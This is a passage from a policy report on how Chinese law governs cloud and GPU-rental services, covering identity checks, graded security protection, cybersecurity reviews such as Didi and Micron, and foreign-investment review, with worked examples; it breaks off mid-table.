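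A company that buys GPU time and resells it under its own name is itself providing a cloud service, whether or not it has the required licence, so Article 21 obliges it to identify its own customers. The original provider's records identify the reseller, whose own records should identify the user. If the reseller kept none, investigators would have to rely on payments, logs and phone numbers. Alibaba Cloud's limit of six accounts per ID card makes large-scale trade in accounts harder, but it does little to stop one person from lending out a single account with many GPUs.

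### Who enforces the rules

There is no widely known case of a cloud provider being fined for failing to check a customer's identity, so it is hard to judge how strictly regulators supervise sign-up. One reason for the lack of known fines may be that the large companies refuse to sell to unverified customers. Regulators may also prefer to correct failures privately. Article 64 of the Cybersecurity Law encourages this, since it starts with an order to correct and reserves fines for serious cases or operators that refuse.

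The police have gone further in preparing to punish fraud and those who assist it. In June 2025, Chongqing's police issued a revised schedule of penalties under the fraud law. The schedule took effect on 1 July and sets a standard penalty for each level of seriousness, so that officers in different districts punish similar conduct alike. The revision suggests that police use the schedule regularly, but it doesn't show how many cases, if any, involved cloud accounts.

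### The 2026 draft law on cybercrime

The police ministry's draft cybercrime law, published in January 2026, would tighten identity checks considerably. It was open for public comment until 2 March (CMS, *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*, 2026). Later that month, Nie expected the legislature to pass it by late 2027, possibly with softer details after objections from economic agencies (*New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, 2026).

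Article 16 of the draft would require providers to check account holders repeatedly. The authorities could demand more frequent checks in places or periods with a lot of online crime, and providers would have to promptly check any account with abnormal activity. Users who failed a check would face restrictions or lose the service, but could object. Article 17 would allow regulators to order a new check of risky accounts, through the national identity service or by other means. Article 18 would require providers to limit the number of accounts per customer according to state rules, which could replace the limits companies now set themselves.

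Providers that neglected these checks would face fines of up to 5 million yuan, the same as under the fraud law. The draft would also punish people who disrupt the real-name system, for example by holding large numbers of accounts in other people's names without good reason. One clause is aimed at people who use tools that switch their internet address to get around registration checks and open accounts in bulk. Nie argues, partly on the basis of this clause, that the draft would make technical anonymity "virtually impossible to achieve", but this overstates the clause's scope. Article 14 does contain a broader ban on software that evades state supervision, which could catch many more users.

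Article 13 would require customers of several services, including server hosting and space rental, to register their real identity, the installation address and the "scope of use". No current real-name rule requires cloud customers to state the scope of use, so this article would matter most to anyone who wants to know what rented computers are for. Unlike Articles 19 and 39, it doesn't name cloud services, but its list ends with an "etc." that could include them. Whether a company that rents GPUs has to declare a purpose may therefore depend on the final wording.

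Article 19 explicitly forbids anyone to provide cloud computing, or to pool and lease computing power, for people they know to be committing offences online. The fine would be up to ten times the illegal income, or up to 500,000 yuan if that income was below 50,000 yuan. The authorities could also revoke the provider's licence, and in serious cases the police could detain offenders for up to 15 days. The knowledge requirement protects a provider that rents out chips without asking questions, but if Article 13 required providers to record each customer's intended use, they would find it much harder to claim ignorance.

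## Graded security duties for clouds and their tenants

Real-name checks identify cloud customers to the authorities, and the Multi-Level Protection Scheme (MLPS) also shows the police which systems a customer runs, if those systems are important enough. Under Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law, a cloud provider and each of its tenants must make someone responsible for security, defend against viruses and intrusions, back up important data and keep logs. Any further duties depend on the system's grade.

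The procedure comes from the 2007 Administrative Measures (*信息安全等级保护管理办法*), which predate the law by ten years, and from opinions that the police ministry issued in July 2020. DigiChina translated the opinions into English as *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020). The ministry addressed the opinions to central government bodies and centrally owned companies, but wrote most of the duties for network operators in general.

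### How a system gets its grade

The operator itself proposes the grade, based on whose interests a failure would harm and how badly. The table combines the 2007 definitions with a translator's note in CSET's English text of the law. The note adds exceptionally serious harm to individuals at level 2. Any one harm in a row is enough to put a system at that level.

| Level | Harm to people and organisations | Harm to social order or the public interest | Harm to national security | Independent test |
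|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | – | – | No interval set |
| 2 | Serious or exceptionally serious | Some | – | No interval set |
| 3 | – | Serious | Some | At least once a year |
| 4 | – | Exceptionally serious | Serious | At least every six months |
| 5 | – | – | Exceptionally serious | As special security needs require |

The testing intervals come from the 2007 Measures. The 2020 opinions call for a test every year at level 3 and above, so the ministry may now accept one test a year at level 4.

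Harm to private interests alone never takes a system above level 2. A system whose failure would ruin a company or expose the secrets of a few hundred people would still be level 2, unless the failure also affected public order, the public interest or national security. Higher grades depend on how much the state and the public rely on the system.

### From grade to certificate

A new level 3 system goes through six steps:

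1. **Grading.** The operator sets the grade while it is still planning the system. If a government department oversees its industry, that department must approve the grade.
2. **Expert review.** A national committee reviews proposed grades of 4 and above. For level 3, the operator needs an expert opinion to include in its filing.
3. **Building.** The operator installs the protections for its grade, normally following GB/T 22239, the baseline standard.
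4. **Testing.** An outside testing firm that meets the state's conditions checks the system. Under the 2020 opinions, a new system of level 3 or above must go through this test before it starts work.
5. **Filing.** The operator files with the police of its city within 30 days of launch. The police have ten working days to issue a certificate, demand corrections or tell the operator to reconsider the grade.
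6. **Checks.** The operator inspects its own system every year and repeats the outside test, and the police carry out inspections, which a later section covers.

Level 1 systems need no filing, and level 2 systems need only a filing form. For level 3 and above, the operator also submits a diagram and description of the network, its security staff and rules, the design of its protections, a list of its security products with their certificates, the test report, the expert opinion and any departmental approval.

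This gives operators a reason to choose a low grade. A company that grades its system at level 2 avoids the yearly test and most of the documents, and one that grades it at level 1 never has to show the police its reasoning. The police can correct a grade that looks too low in a filing, but they receive no filing for a system that should be at level 2 and is graded at level 1.

Systems that handle state secrets fall under a separate scheme run by the secrecy authorities, with protections at least as strong as those of levels 3 to 5. An ordinary graded system may not process state secrets, whatever its level.

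### What the 2019 standards add for clouds

GB/T 28448-2019, the national standard for testing graded systems, took effect on 1 December 2019. The police ministry's Third Research Institute is listed first among the organisations that drafted it. The standard sets out how to check each baseline requirement by interviewing staff, examining documents and settings, and running technical tests. Levels 1 to 4 each have a general list of checks and extra lists for clouds, mobile networks, connected devices and industrial control systems. The standard leaves out level 5, which has its own arrangements.

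Clouds need extra rules because the provider and the tenant both control the same machine. The provider grades its platform, which *GB/T 22239-2019* (Standards of China, 2019), an English version of the baseline, defines as the cloud infrastructure and the provider's service software. The tenant separately grades whatever it runs on that platform, so it can't rely on the provider's certificate to cover its own systems.

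The division of work between them depends on what the tenant buys.

| What the tenant buys | What the provider must secure | What the tenant must secure |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Hardware and the hypervisor, the software that splits one server into several virtual ones | Operating system, databases and other supporting software, applications |
| A platform | All of that, plus the operating system and supporting software | Its own applications |
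| Finished software | All of that, plus the application | Its users and its own share of the application's settings |

A hospital that rents a virtual server is responsible for updating its operating system, while the provider is responsible for preventing an attacker from breaking out of one tenant's virtual server into another's. When a company rents a whole GPU server with no hypervisor, the provider is responsible for little more than the hardware and the network around it.

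#### Location

Even at level 1, a cloud's infrastructure must be in mainland China. The tester interviews the machine-room manager and reads the construction plan to confirm that the servers, storage, network equipment and management platform are there. Customers' data and their users' personal information must also stay on the mainland, unless they are exported under the rules on data exports.

At level 3, the provider must also run and maintain the platform from the mainland. Engineers abroad may work on it only in line with state rules. This matters most to Amazon's and Microsoft's partnerships with Chinese operators, since an engineer in Seattle who logs in to repair a server in Beijing is doing maintenance from abroad.

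#### The platform's grade as a ceiling

A cloud platform may not host a system graded higher than itself. The rule applies from level 1 up, and testers check it by comparing the platform's filing documents with those of the systems it hosts. Providers that want government or hospital customers therefore need a platform graded at least level 3, even if most of their tenants run nothing above level 1.

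#### Access to tenants' data

At level 3, a cloud provider or outside contractor may have management rights over a customer's data only with the customer's authorisation. The tester checks how customers give permission and, if the provider has such rights, looks for proof that the customer agreed. The level 1 requirements for clouds don't include this rule.

Other level 3 clauses make this easier to enforce. Tenants must be able to audit what the provider does to their systems and data, even when it only looks something up. The provider must let them manage their own encryption keys and check where their data and backups are. When a contract ends, it must return all the data and delete its own copies. These clauses don't override the provider's duty to help the police.

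#### Watching for attacks by tenants

A level 3 provider must also detect attacks that its own customers launch, and record each attack's type, time and traffic volume. The tester simulates an attack from inside the cloud and looks for it in the logs. The provider's equipment should be able to detect virtual machines that behave maliciously, for example by using too much computing power or bandwidth.

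This is the closest the cloud clauses come to monitoring how tenants use compute. But the purpose is to protect other tenants, and a company that runs its rented GPUs at full capacity for a month is using what it paid for, so a training run would be unlikely to look like an attack.

### Three tenants on one cloud

A provider in Shanghai with a level 3 platform might rent space on it to a shop in Harbin, a hospital in Chengdu and an AI company in Hangzhou.

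The provider files the full set of documents with the Shanghai police. The documents show how the platform is laid out, who is in charge of its security, which security products protect it and what weaknesses the testers found, but they don't have to include a list of tenants. If the provider also runs part of the platform from another province, it files documents for that part with the police there.

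A tea shop in Harbin sells through a small website. If the site went down, the owner would lose some sales and a few customers would be annoyed, so level 1 is a fair grade under China's graded protection scheme. The shop must still protect its site, but it files nothing under the scheme. The Harbin police know about the website only from its separate registration with them.

The hospital's records system would probably be level 3. Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)*, an English outline of the baseline, lists healthcare among the sectors for this level. The grade formally depends on potential harm, so a small clinic's system might be graded lower. A large hospital that could not open its records would have to turn patients away, which seriously harms the public interest. The hospital files with the police in Chengdu, and its network diagram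 should show that the records are on a cloud in Shanghai. It also pays for its own yearly test, which covers the parts it controls.

The AI company's training cluster is harder to grade. Its failure would mainly hurt the company, which might lose weeks of work and a lot of money. That suggests level 2, and the company would send a form to the Hangzhou police. Under the 2020 opinions, the operator bases the grade on the network's function, the range of its service, the people it serves and the data it handles. The police could therefore learn that the cluster exists and that the company uses it to train AI. The Measures don't require the company to report how many chips it rents, which model it is training or how long each run takes.

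The company might need a higher grade if its training data were sensitive, or if a stolen model could harm national security. At level 3, the police would receive the network diagram, which could give them a good idea of the cluster's size. If the company offers the finished model to the public, the system that answers users' questions is a separate network with its own grade. A popular chatbot is easier to place at level 3 than the cluster that trained it.

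A cluster's level therefore depends on the damage its failure would do, not on what the model trained on it could do. Two identical clusters could have different levels because one belongs to a start-up and the other serves a ministry. If the AI company later won a contract for a level 4 system, it would have to put that system on another cloud.

### Fines before and after the 2025 amendment

The 2007 Measures contain no fines of their own. The police could warn the operator of a level 3 system, report it to its superiors and order it to correct its conduct. The Cybersecurity Law introduced fines in 2017, originally in Article 59 and now in Article 61. The table compares the amounts, in yuan, for an ordinary network operator.

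| Situation | Until the end of 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | Order to correct and warning | The same, with an optional fine of 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Operator refuses to correct, or the failure causes harm | 10,000 to 100,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | No separate fine | 500,000 to 2 million |
| Exceptionally severe consequences | No separate fine | 2 million to 10 million |

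Managers can also be fined. The maximum for a responsible manager at an ordinary operator has risen from 50,000 yuan under the old law to 1 million (about US$147,000), and other employees who are directly responsible can be fined too. Fines for operators of critical information infrastructure start higher. These operators may be fined 50,000 to 100,000 yuan at the first finding, and the fine rises to between 100,000 and 1 million yuan if they refuse to correct the problem.

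Article 61's example of exceptionally severe consequences is critical infrastructure losing its main functions. But the paragraph covers both kinds of operator, so on its wording a cloud provider not designated as a critical infrastructure operator might face the top fine if its failure shut down an electricity grid's systems. Article 62 applies the same two upper bands of fines to companies that leave known flaws in their products and services unrepaired, or plant malicious programs in them, if the consequences are as bad.

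The new power to fine operators as soon as the police find a problem will probably affect more companies than the 10 million yuan maximum fine. Before 2026, an operator whose poor security had caused no harm could wait until the police found the problem, then fix it and pay nothing. It now risks a small fine straight away.

### Changes to filings and test reports

The police ministry revised the paperwork in 2025 with two official letters, No. 1001 of 8 March and No. 1846 of 27 April. The second answers 24 questions about the first. *网络安全 2026*, a yearly report by the Chinese security company NSFOCUS (2026), summarises both letters.

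Operators must now update their filings and add a survey of the data they hold, which earlier filings did not include. The April letter also covers how long a certificate lasts and which police office handles it. For an AI company with a filed training cluster, the survey may matter more than the rest of the form because it could show the police what kind of data the company trains on.

Testing firms now rate each system as compliant, basically compliant or non-compliant, instead of scoring it out of 100. Their reports have a new appendix on major risks and what the operator has done about them. The reports must also give more detail on penetration tests, in which the testers try to break in, and show how the operator divides its network into security zones.

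The letters also make a level 5 grade an important factor in deciding whether a system is critical information infrastructure, though the ministry added that the two are not the same.

The main change in 2026 was to police inspections. USITO's *MPS Released Measures for Cyberspace Security Supervision and Inspection* (2026), a notice from an American technology trade group, reports that the police may check networks on site or remotely under rules in force since 1 October. These checks can include penetration tests, which let the police compare an operator's documents with what they find on its network.

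### How well operators comply

There is little public evidence on compliance. The most relevant figures come from NSFOCUS, which scans the internet for machines with any of four risky ports open. A port is a numbered entry point through which a computer accepts connections, and these four are used to copy files, log in remotely, control a Windows desktop and manage containers, the software packages in which many cloud programs run. In 2025 the company counted 10,030,303 such machines or services in China, 6.5 percent more than a year earlier.

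Even at level 1, the testing standard has an item on closing high-risk ports that a system doesn't need. Ten million open high-risk ports suggest that many operators neglect it, but the figure can't show how many, because an administrator may need remote login and protect it well. The count also covers systems of every grade, including the many that nobody tests.

Alibaba Cloud hosted about a third of the total, more than any other operator. That fits its size and doesn't mean that its platform would fail a test. Tenants usually decide which ports to open on the machines they rent, so the figure is better evidence of weakness on the tenants' side, where thousands of small companies look after their own operating systems. NSFOCUS also found that growing numbers of ports for remote login and container management were opening as companies moved more of their work to the cloud.

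According to NSFOCUS, Hong Kong ranks fifth among Chinese regions in networked machines but first in machines with risky ports, with about 2.1 million. The company suggests that mainland provinces manage security better on average. The MLPS doesn't apply in Hong Kong, so the difference could be evidence that it works. However, Hong Kong also attracts customers who want to avoid mainland checks, and they may run less careful systems wherever they go. NSFOCUS also sells security products, so it benefits from stricter rules.

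### Paperwork, domestic products and the case for a baseline

Critics complain that the scheme rewards paperwork, and some of the tests support this. The tester confirms a cloud's location mostly by asking the manager and reading a plan, and many items in the general list require only that a policy exists. Scoring out of 100 probably made this worse, because an operator could offset a dangerous security gap with good marks for its documents. The three verdicts and the appendix on major risks look like an attempt to fix that, and NSFOCUS reads them as a move away from merely passing the test.

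The tests become more practical as the grade rises. At level 1, the tester checks that the provider has set up barriers between its customers' networks. At level 3, the tester must also test whether they work. The complaint about paperwork is therefore most convincing at the lower levels, where the Measures set no date for an independent test and the operator can mostly grade itself.

The 2007 Measures explicitly favour domestic products. Under Article 21, security products in systems of level 3 and above must come from companies with Chinese investors or state control, and their core technology must be Chinese intellectual property. Article 22 requires testing firms to have Chinese owners and to employ only Chinese citizens. Article 37 bars foreign encryption products from graded systems, but this ban may no longer reflect practice because the 2020 opinions refer operators to the newer Encryption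 Law.

The 2020 opinions cover products in general but are less strict, directing operators at level 3 and above to "vigorously use secure and trustworthy network products and services". This wording doesn't exclude foreign suppliers, but it gives a cautious hospital little reason to choose one. Article 21 covers security products, such as firewalls, so it wouldn't by itself prevent a level 3 cloud from using American GPUs.

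Some of these rules can be defended on security grounds. A testing firm learns where a hospital or power company is weakest, and many governments would hesitate to give that job to a foreign firm. The security argument is much weaker for products, because a firewall's ownership doesn't show whether it works, and such rules can leave an operator with a certified product that is worse than the alternatives.

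The best defence of the scheme is that its cloud clauses give tenants protections a careful customer would want anywhere. Providers must keep customers separated from one another, let them control their own keys, record what the provider does with their data and return that data when the contract ends. A small hospital could not negotiate these terms with Alibaba or Tencent on its own, but it gets them because the provider needs a level 3 certificate to win customers like it. None of these protections depends on where the firewall was made.

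## Three kinds of security review, and which of them reach the cloud

A cloud provider that holds the right licence, verifies its customers and runs a certified platform can still lose a sale on national-security grounds. China has three procedures that can cause this, and their names are easy to confuse. They differ in what officials examine and who has to apply.

| | Cybersecurity review | Cloud service security assessment | Foreign-investment security review |
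|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Purchases by critical infrastructure operators; some platforms' data handling and foreign listings | A cloud platform for government bodies and critical infrastructure operators | A foreign investor's project or stake in a sensitive field |
| Applicant | The buyer or the platform company | The cloud provider | The investor or its Chinese partner |
| Host | CAC | CAC | National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency |
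| Compulsory? | If national security may be affected | No, but buyers can insist on it | Yes, in the listed fields |
| Current rules in force since | February 2022 | September 2019 | January 2021 |

### Cybersecurity review: who has to apply

The Cybersecurity Law has required reviews of sensitive purchases since 2017, but for the first three years officials worked from interim rules. Twelve agencies then wrote a permanent procedure, which took effect in June 2020, according to DigiChina. The current Cybersecurity Review Measures replaced it in February 2022 and added China's securities regulator as the 13th agency.

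The Measures require critical information infrastructure operators to apply for review before buying network products or services that affect or may affect national security. Online platform operators also come under review if their data handling affects or may affect national security.

The list of products in Article 21 includes "high-performance computers and servers" and "cloud computing services", in DigiChina's translation. A critical operator therefore can't avoid review by buying GPU servers instead of renting them. An ordinary AI start-up isn't a critical operator, so it can buy or rent them without applying for review.

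The buyer has to predict the risk itself. Industry regulators may write guidelines to help, but don't have to. If the buyer decides that a purchase could affect national security, it sends CAC's review office an analysis of the risk and the contract it intends to sign. The buyer must also make the supplier promise to cooperate, not to use its position to illegally take user data or control equipment, and not to cut off supplies or technical support "without reasonable grounds". The Measures don't specify whether obeying an American export ban would count as reasonable grounds.

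The test is clearer for a platform company that wants to list abroad. Article 7 requires any platform operator that holds the personal information of more than a million users to apply for a review first. CAC has explained that the operator must apply before submitting its listing papers to the foreign exchange. White & Case's *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022* reads the Chinese wording as excluding listings in Hong Kong, though the agencies could still start a review of one themselves.

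It is unclear how this test applies to a cloud company. The Measures don't define a platform operator, and China Briefing's *A Close Reading of China's New Cybersecurity Review Measures* suggests that any data-rich consumer technology company might qualify. A provider with a million individual account holders should expect to apply. One with 20,000 business tenants might hold far fewer records of its own while storing its tenants' records on hundreds of millions of people. The Measures don't settle whether the provider "holds" the tenants' records too, so a cautious company would ask CAC.

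### What reviewers weigh, and how long they take

Article 10 lists the risks that reviewers assess:

- somebody could use the product to control, disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure;
- an interruption in supply could stop the infrastructure from working;
- the product may be insecure or opaque, come from too few sources, or depend on a supply line that politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could cut;
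- the supplier may not comply with Chinese law;
- important data or large amounts of personal information could be stolen, leaked, misused or illegally sent abroad;
- a listing could let a foreign government influence or control infrastructure or data;
- anything else could harm security.

The third item matters most to foreign suppliers because it lets reviewers treat a supplier's home government as a risk. An American chip could pass every technical test and still be judged risky because the US government might stop its sale.

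The Measures set these time limits:

1. The review office has 10 working days from receiving a complete application to decide whether a review is necessary.
2. If it is, the office completes a preliminary review within 30 working days, or 45 in complex cases, and sends a draft conclusion to the other agencies.
3. The agencies reply within 15 working days. (The English translation omits "working", which is in the Chinese text.)
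4. If they agree, the office informs the applicant of the result. If not, a special review begins, which should generally take no more than 90 working days, though the office can extend it.

An uncontroversial review can take 55 to 70 working days, or about three months. A disputed one can take 160 working days, or more than seven months, not counting time spent supplying extra documents. The Central Commission for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a Party body, must also approve the conclusion of a special review.

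The agencies can also start a review without any application, if the same commission approves. This power covers any product, service or data handling that they believe may affect national security, so a company outside the first two groups could still be reviewed. During a review, the company must take whatever steps the reviewers require to reduce the risk. It can report reviewers who are biased or breach confidentiality, but the Measures contain no procedure for appealing the result.

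Article 67 of the Cybersecurity Law punishes critical operators that use a product that failed a security review or never went through a required one. The authorities order the operator to stop using the product and to remove the effects on national security. They also fine the operator one to ten times the purchase price and the responsible staff 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. For a 50 million yuan order (about US$7.4 million), the operator would be fined 50 to 500 million yuan, while the highest fine for neglecting ordinary security duties is 10 million. The supplier loses the business but isn't fined under Article 67.

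### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later, CAC announced a cybersecurity review and barred the app from registering new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove the app.

The rules then in force covered purchases by critical operators, and DigiChina noted at the time that their legal connection to a share listing was unclear. CAC began revising the Measures on 10 July, according to China Briefing. The million-user rule was thus a response to Didi, which had never been subject to it.

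The review lasted more than a year. In July 2022 CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about US$1.2 billion, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. It listed 16 violations, most involving personal data. Didi had, for example, collected facial-recognition data on some 107 million passengers and almost 12 million screenshots from users' phones. CAC also said that Didi's data handling had seriously affected national security, but it withheld the details, citing national security.

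The review gave CAC access to Didi's data, but CAC based the fine on ordinary data law, namely the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It did not use Article 67, which sets fines as a multiple of the purchase price. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022 and could register new users again from January 2023.

The Didi case suggests that the consequences of a review for a cloud company depend less on the purchase or listing that prompted it than on what officials find. A provider that keeps careful records of its customers' data has less to fear than Didi did, but it can't limit the inquiry to one contract.

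### Micron

The Micron case concerned hardware made by an American company, whose memory chips are a type used in nearly every server. On 31 March 2023 CAC announced a review of the products Micron sold in China, to protect the supply chain of critical infrastructure. On 21 May CAC announced that the products had failed. It said they had "relatively serious" cybersecurity problems that created a major risk to that supply chain, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron.

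CAC published no technical evidence. It didn't name a faulty model, describe a vulnerability or report an attack. Everyone the order didn't cover could keep buying the same chips.

Micron estimated that the decision put about half of its sales to companies headquartered in China at risk, or a low-double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. The ban covered only critical operators, but its effect went well beyond them. A cloud company that sells to banks or power stations has good reason to avoid a part that its customers can't buy, even if the company may legally use it.

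### Security or retaliation?

Many American officials and commentators saw the Micron decision as revenge for export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and blacklisted Yangtze Memory, a Chinese competitor of Micron, that December. CAC announced its review on the same day that Japan announced its own limits on chipmaking equipment. It published the result on the last day of a G7 summit in Japan, where leaders discussed economic pressure from China. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had "no basis in fact".

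Micron was also a convenient target because buyers could switch with little disruption to similar chips from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix or, in some cases, from Chinese companies. China had far fewer substitutes for advanced AI chips at the time.

Beijing says the Micron review protected critical infrastructure and that foreign companies are welcome in China if they obey its laws. Supporters can point to CAC's earlier reviews of Chinese companies, which retaliation against the United States can't explain. Those companies include Didi, the recruitment app Boss Zhipin, the freight company Full Truck Alliance and CNKI, a database of academic papers. CAC fined CNKI 50 million yuan in 2023 after reviewing it.

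However, those reviews were mainly about data. They show that CAC is willing to be hard on Chinese companies but provide little evidence about how it judges a foreign supplier's hardware.

A better defence of the Micron review relies on Article 10, which makes political risks to supply a legitimate factor. American export controls had made every American chip supplier less dependable for Chinese buyers, so a review prompted by those controls could be both a response to Washington and a sensible precaution. But CAC didn't give this reason. It announced that it had found cybersecurity problems in Micron's products, which should also have worried the many ordinary companies that continued to use them. The Cybersecurity Law requires suppliers to fix vulnerabilities and tell their users, yet CAC announced no vulnerability for Micron to fix.

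Given the timing and the missing evidence, retaliation was probably at least part of the motive. The procedure itself is harder to dismiss, because many governments check what goes into their power grids, and the United States has restricted Huawei equipment without publishing proof that Huawei spied through it. Article 27 of China's Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations, in DigiChina's translation, guards against favouritism by forbidding inspectors to make an operator buy a particular brand, but the Cybersecurity Review Measures contain no similar rule.

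### The cloud service security assessment

In July 2019 CAC, MIIT, the planning agency and the Ministry of Finance created a separate procedure for assessing cloud platforms that sell to Party and government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. It took effect that September. Providers "may apply" for the assessment, according to DigiChina's translation of the rules, so it is formally voluntary. The results are meant as a reference for buyers. CAC says in its answers to common questions that the procedure should make those buyers more confident about moving their systems and data to the cloud.

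The provider submits a security plan, a report on its business continuity and supply chain, and an analysis of how easily customers could move their data elsewhere. A technical institution tests the platform, and a group of experts reviews the findings. The four agencies then consider the experts' recommendation, and CAC makes and publishes the final decision. Unlike the Measures for cybersecurity review, these rules set no time limits for officials.

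#### What the assessors examine

Under Article 3, assessors consider the provider's credit record, finances, security management, supply chain security and ability to stay in business. They also look at how easily a customer could leave, and at the background and turnover of the provider's staff, especially those who can see customers' data or collect metadata (records about the data, such as who opened a file and when).

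The rules don't explicitly require assessors to check whether a foreign government could force the provider to hand over data or switch off the service, but assessors could still raise the question. An engineer abroad with access to customers' data would come up under staff background, and dependence on an American company's software under supply chain. The article also ends with "other factors that may affect cloud service security". A provider can't tell in advance how much weight assessors would give such a risk, and assessors don't have to explain the weight they gave it.

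The tests rest mainly on GB/T 31168, a recommended standard for the security capabilities of cloud services. It covers subjects including access control, maintenance, backup, auditing and staff. A revised method for testing against it took effect on 1 February 2026. The contents list of *Cloud computing service security capability assessment method* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025) has separate items on purchasing, outside services and the security design of the developers' products. A platform built on someone else's technology would face the most questions on these items.

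#### How long a pass lasts, and who has one

A pass is valid for three years, and the provider must apply for a new one at least six months before it expires. Each platform needs its own pass, so a company with a public cloud and a government cloud applies twice. CAC's office does spot checks and can revoke a pass. A provider that shuts down an assessed platform must give its customers and the office six months' notice and help the customers move.

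The provider must also apply for a new assessment if its controlling owner changes, for example through a foreign takeover, even if the platform's servers and code stay the same.

CAC publishes a register of platforms that have passed. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, reports that CAC updated the register on 12 March 2025 and that it included Tencent Cloud and a platform of China Mobile in Sichuan. Platforms that had passed an earlier review for government clouds didn't have to apply again when the new procedure began.

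Because the register is a reference and not a licence, an unassessed platform may legally sell to a ministry, but public buyers often require the assessment anyway. In September 2025, Chinese courts began renting cloud capacity for a single nationwide case-handling system, starting with ten provinces. The specification required platforms to meet both the cloud assessment and level 3 of the graded protection scheme.

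For Beijing's city government cloud, the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's *Technical requirements for construction of government cloud platform* (2023) requires providers to follow GB/T 31168. A provider can't apply for final acceptance until its platform has passed the national security checks that the city's cloud managers require. Alibaba Cloud helped to write this standard, so at least one large provider knew the requirements in advance. Small providers have to pay for the same tests from much smaller revenues, which probably favours the big Chinese clouds more than any rule about nationality does.

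### Foreign-investment security review

The third procedure applies to ownership. Its rules came into force on 18 January 2021, and the National Development and Reform Commission runs it together with the Ministry of Commerce. A foreign investor must report an investment in advance if the business is in or near the defence industry, or if the investor would gain control of a business in certain other important fields, such as energy, infrastructure, key technologies, and information technology and internet services. Holding half the shares counts as control, and so does a smaller stake with enough votes to have a major influence on decisions.

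Officials have 15 working days to decide whether to review a deal, then 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, and they can extend the special review. They can approve the investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already gone ahead, they can order it to sell the shares and return things to how they were before the deal.

Whether an investment needs review depends mostly on the word "important", which the rules don't define. A foreign group's small wholly owned cloud in Pudong under the Circular 107 pilot may not count as important, but buying a company that hosts government systems almost certainly would. MIIT's approval wouldn't settle the matter, because the ministry decides whether a foreigner may own that type of telecom business, while the reviewers decide whether the particular investment is dangerous. The rules also cover investment "by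 other means", which might include control through VIE contracts.

Companies usually have little reason to publicise such reviews, but one involving two listed supermarket chains became public. In 2019, under the earlier rules, Yonghui, a Chinese company with a large foreign shareholder, applied for a review of its plan to raise its stake in its competitor Zhongbai to as much as 40 percent. The planning agency opened a special review, and Yonghui gave up the bid that December. If officials spent months reviewing a supermarket deal, a foreign-backed buyer of a large data-centre company should expect at least as much scrutiny.

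Passing this review doesn't excuse a company from the others. Article 22 of the Cybersecurity Review Measures also requires companies to comply with the rules on foreign investment.

### Are cloud providers themselves critical infrastructure?

Some cloud providers are probably critical infrastructure operators, but outsiders can't tell which. Under the Critical Information Infrastructure Security Protection Regulations, each industry's regulator writes its own rules for identifying critical systems. It considers how important a system is to the industry's core work, how much harm its failure or a data leak would cause, and the effect on other industries. It tells the operator and the police ministry its decision, but the Regulations don't require it to tell the public or the operator's customers.

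A large cloud ranks high on the last of these criteria, since a single fault could stop hospitals, shops and banks at once. The police ministry's 2020 opinions on graded protection, in DigiChina's translation, direct regulators to include cloud platforms that meet the conditions, so the government expects some clouds to be on the lists. Hosting a critical tenant doesn't automatically put a provider on them, because the regulator has to identify the provider's own system.

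If designated, the provider would become a critical operator under Article 37, and its orders for servers and chips could need a cybersecurity review. Had it been designated by 2023, it would also have had to stop buying Micron's products that year. A start-up renting GPUs from the provider wouldn't need to apply for anything or see the review, but the outcome could still determine which chips it could rent. This is the most direct way the review procedure affects AI computing.

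The provider would also have to report any merger to its regulator. The police and the state security agencies would help it vet its key security staff. If its systems changed greatly, the regulator would have three months to reassess whether they were critical.

### A grid company wants to rent AI computing

Suppose a provincial power-grid company wants to rent GPUs from the Chinese operating partner of an American cloud provider, for 40 million yuan a year, to train a model that predicts electricity demand.

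The foreign-investment review doesn't apply, because the grid company is renting a service and nobody is buying a stake in a company. It would become relevant if the American company wanted to buy control of its partner or set up a jointly owned company with the grid company.

The grid company next checks CAC's register of assessed clouds. If the partner's platform isn't listed, the law doesn't forbid the purchase, but the company's own purchasing rules may. The partner could apply for an assessment, but officials have no time limit, so the grid company might wait a long time. If the platform is listed, the grid company has useful evidence of its security, but it still has to consider a cybersecurity review because the Measures make no exception for assessed platforms.

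Energy is among the industries that the Cybersecurity Law lists as critical, and a regulator has very likely notified a company that supplies a whole province that it counts as a critical operator. The company must then apply for review if the purchase may affect national security. If it trains the model on public weather records and old consumption totals, and staff only read the forecasts, it could reasonably conclude that the risk is low. The risk is higher if the training data show where the substations are and how much load they carry, since a leak could guide an attacker, or if the model will one day switch power lines on and off, since a sudden loss of the service could disturb the grid.

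The operating partner is a Chinese company with servers in China, which reduces the concern about data leaving the country. But the software is American, and the partner can't promise that the American company would keep supporting the platform if Washington forbade it. Reviewers may count the risk of losing that support under Article 10, however well the partner runs its data centre.

If the grid company applies, it should allow about three months, or more than seven if the agencies disagree. If it doesn't apply and the authorities later decide that it should have, it faces a fine of 40 to 400 million yuan on a single year's contract and has to move the model elsewhere. A manager weighing those outcomes would probably rent from a Chinese cloud on the register. The duty to apply would remain, since the Measures cover domestic suppliers too, but the company would avoid the reviewers' hardest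 question.

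## What providers must record, report and hand over

Few cloud companies will go through a cybersecurity review, but all must keep records and share some of them with the state. The table groups these duties by what triggers them.

| Trigger | What the provider does | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the link is permanent | Runs an information-security management system connected to the telecom authority | MIIT's provincial offices |
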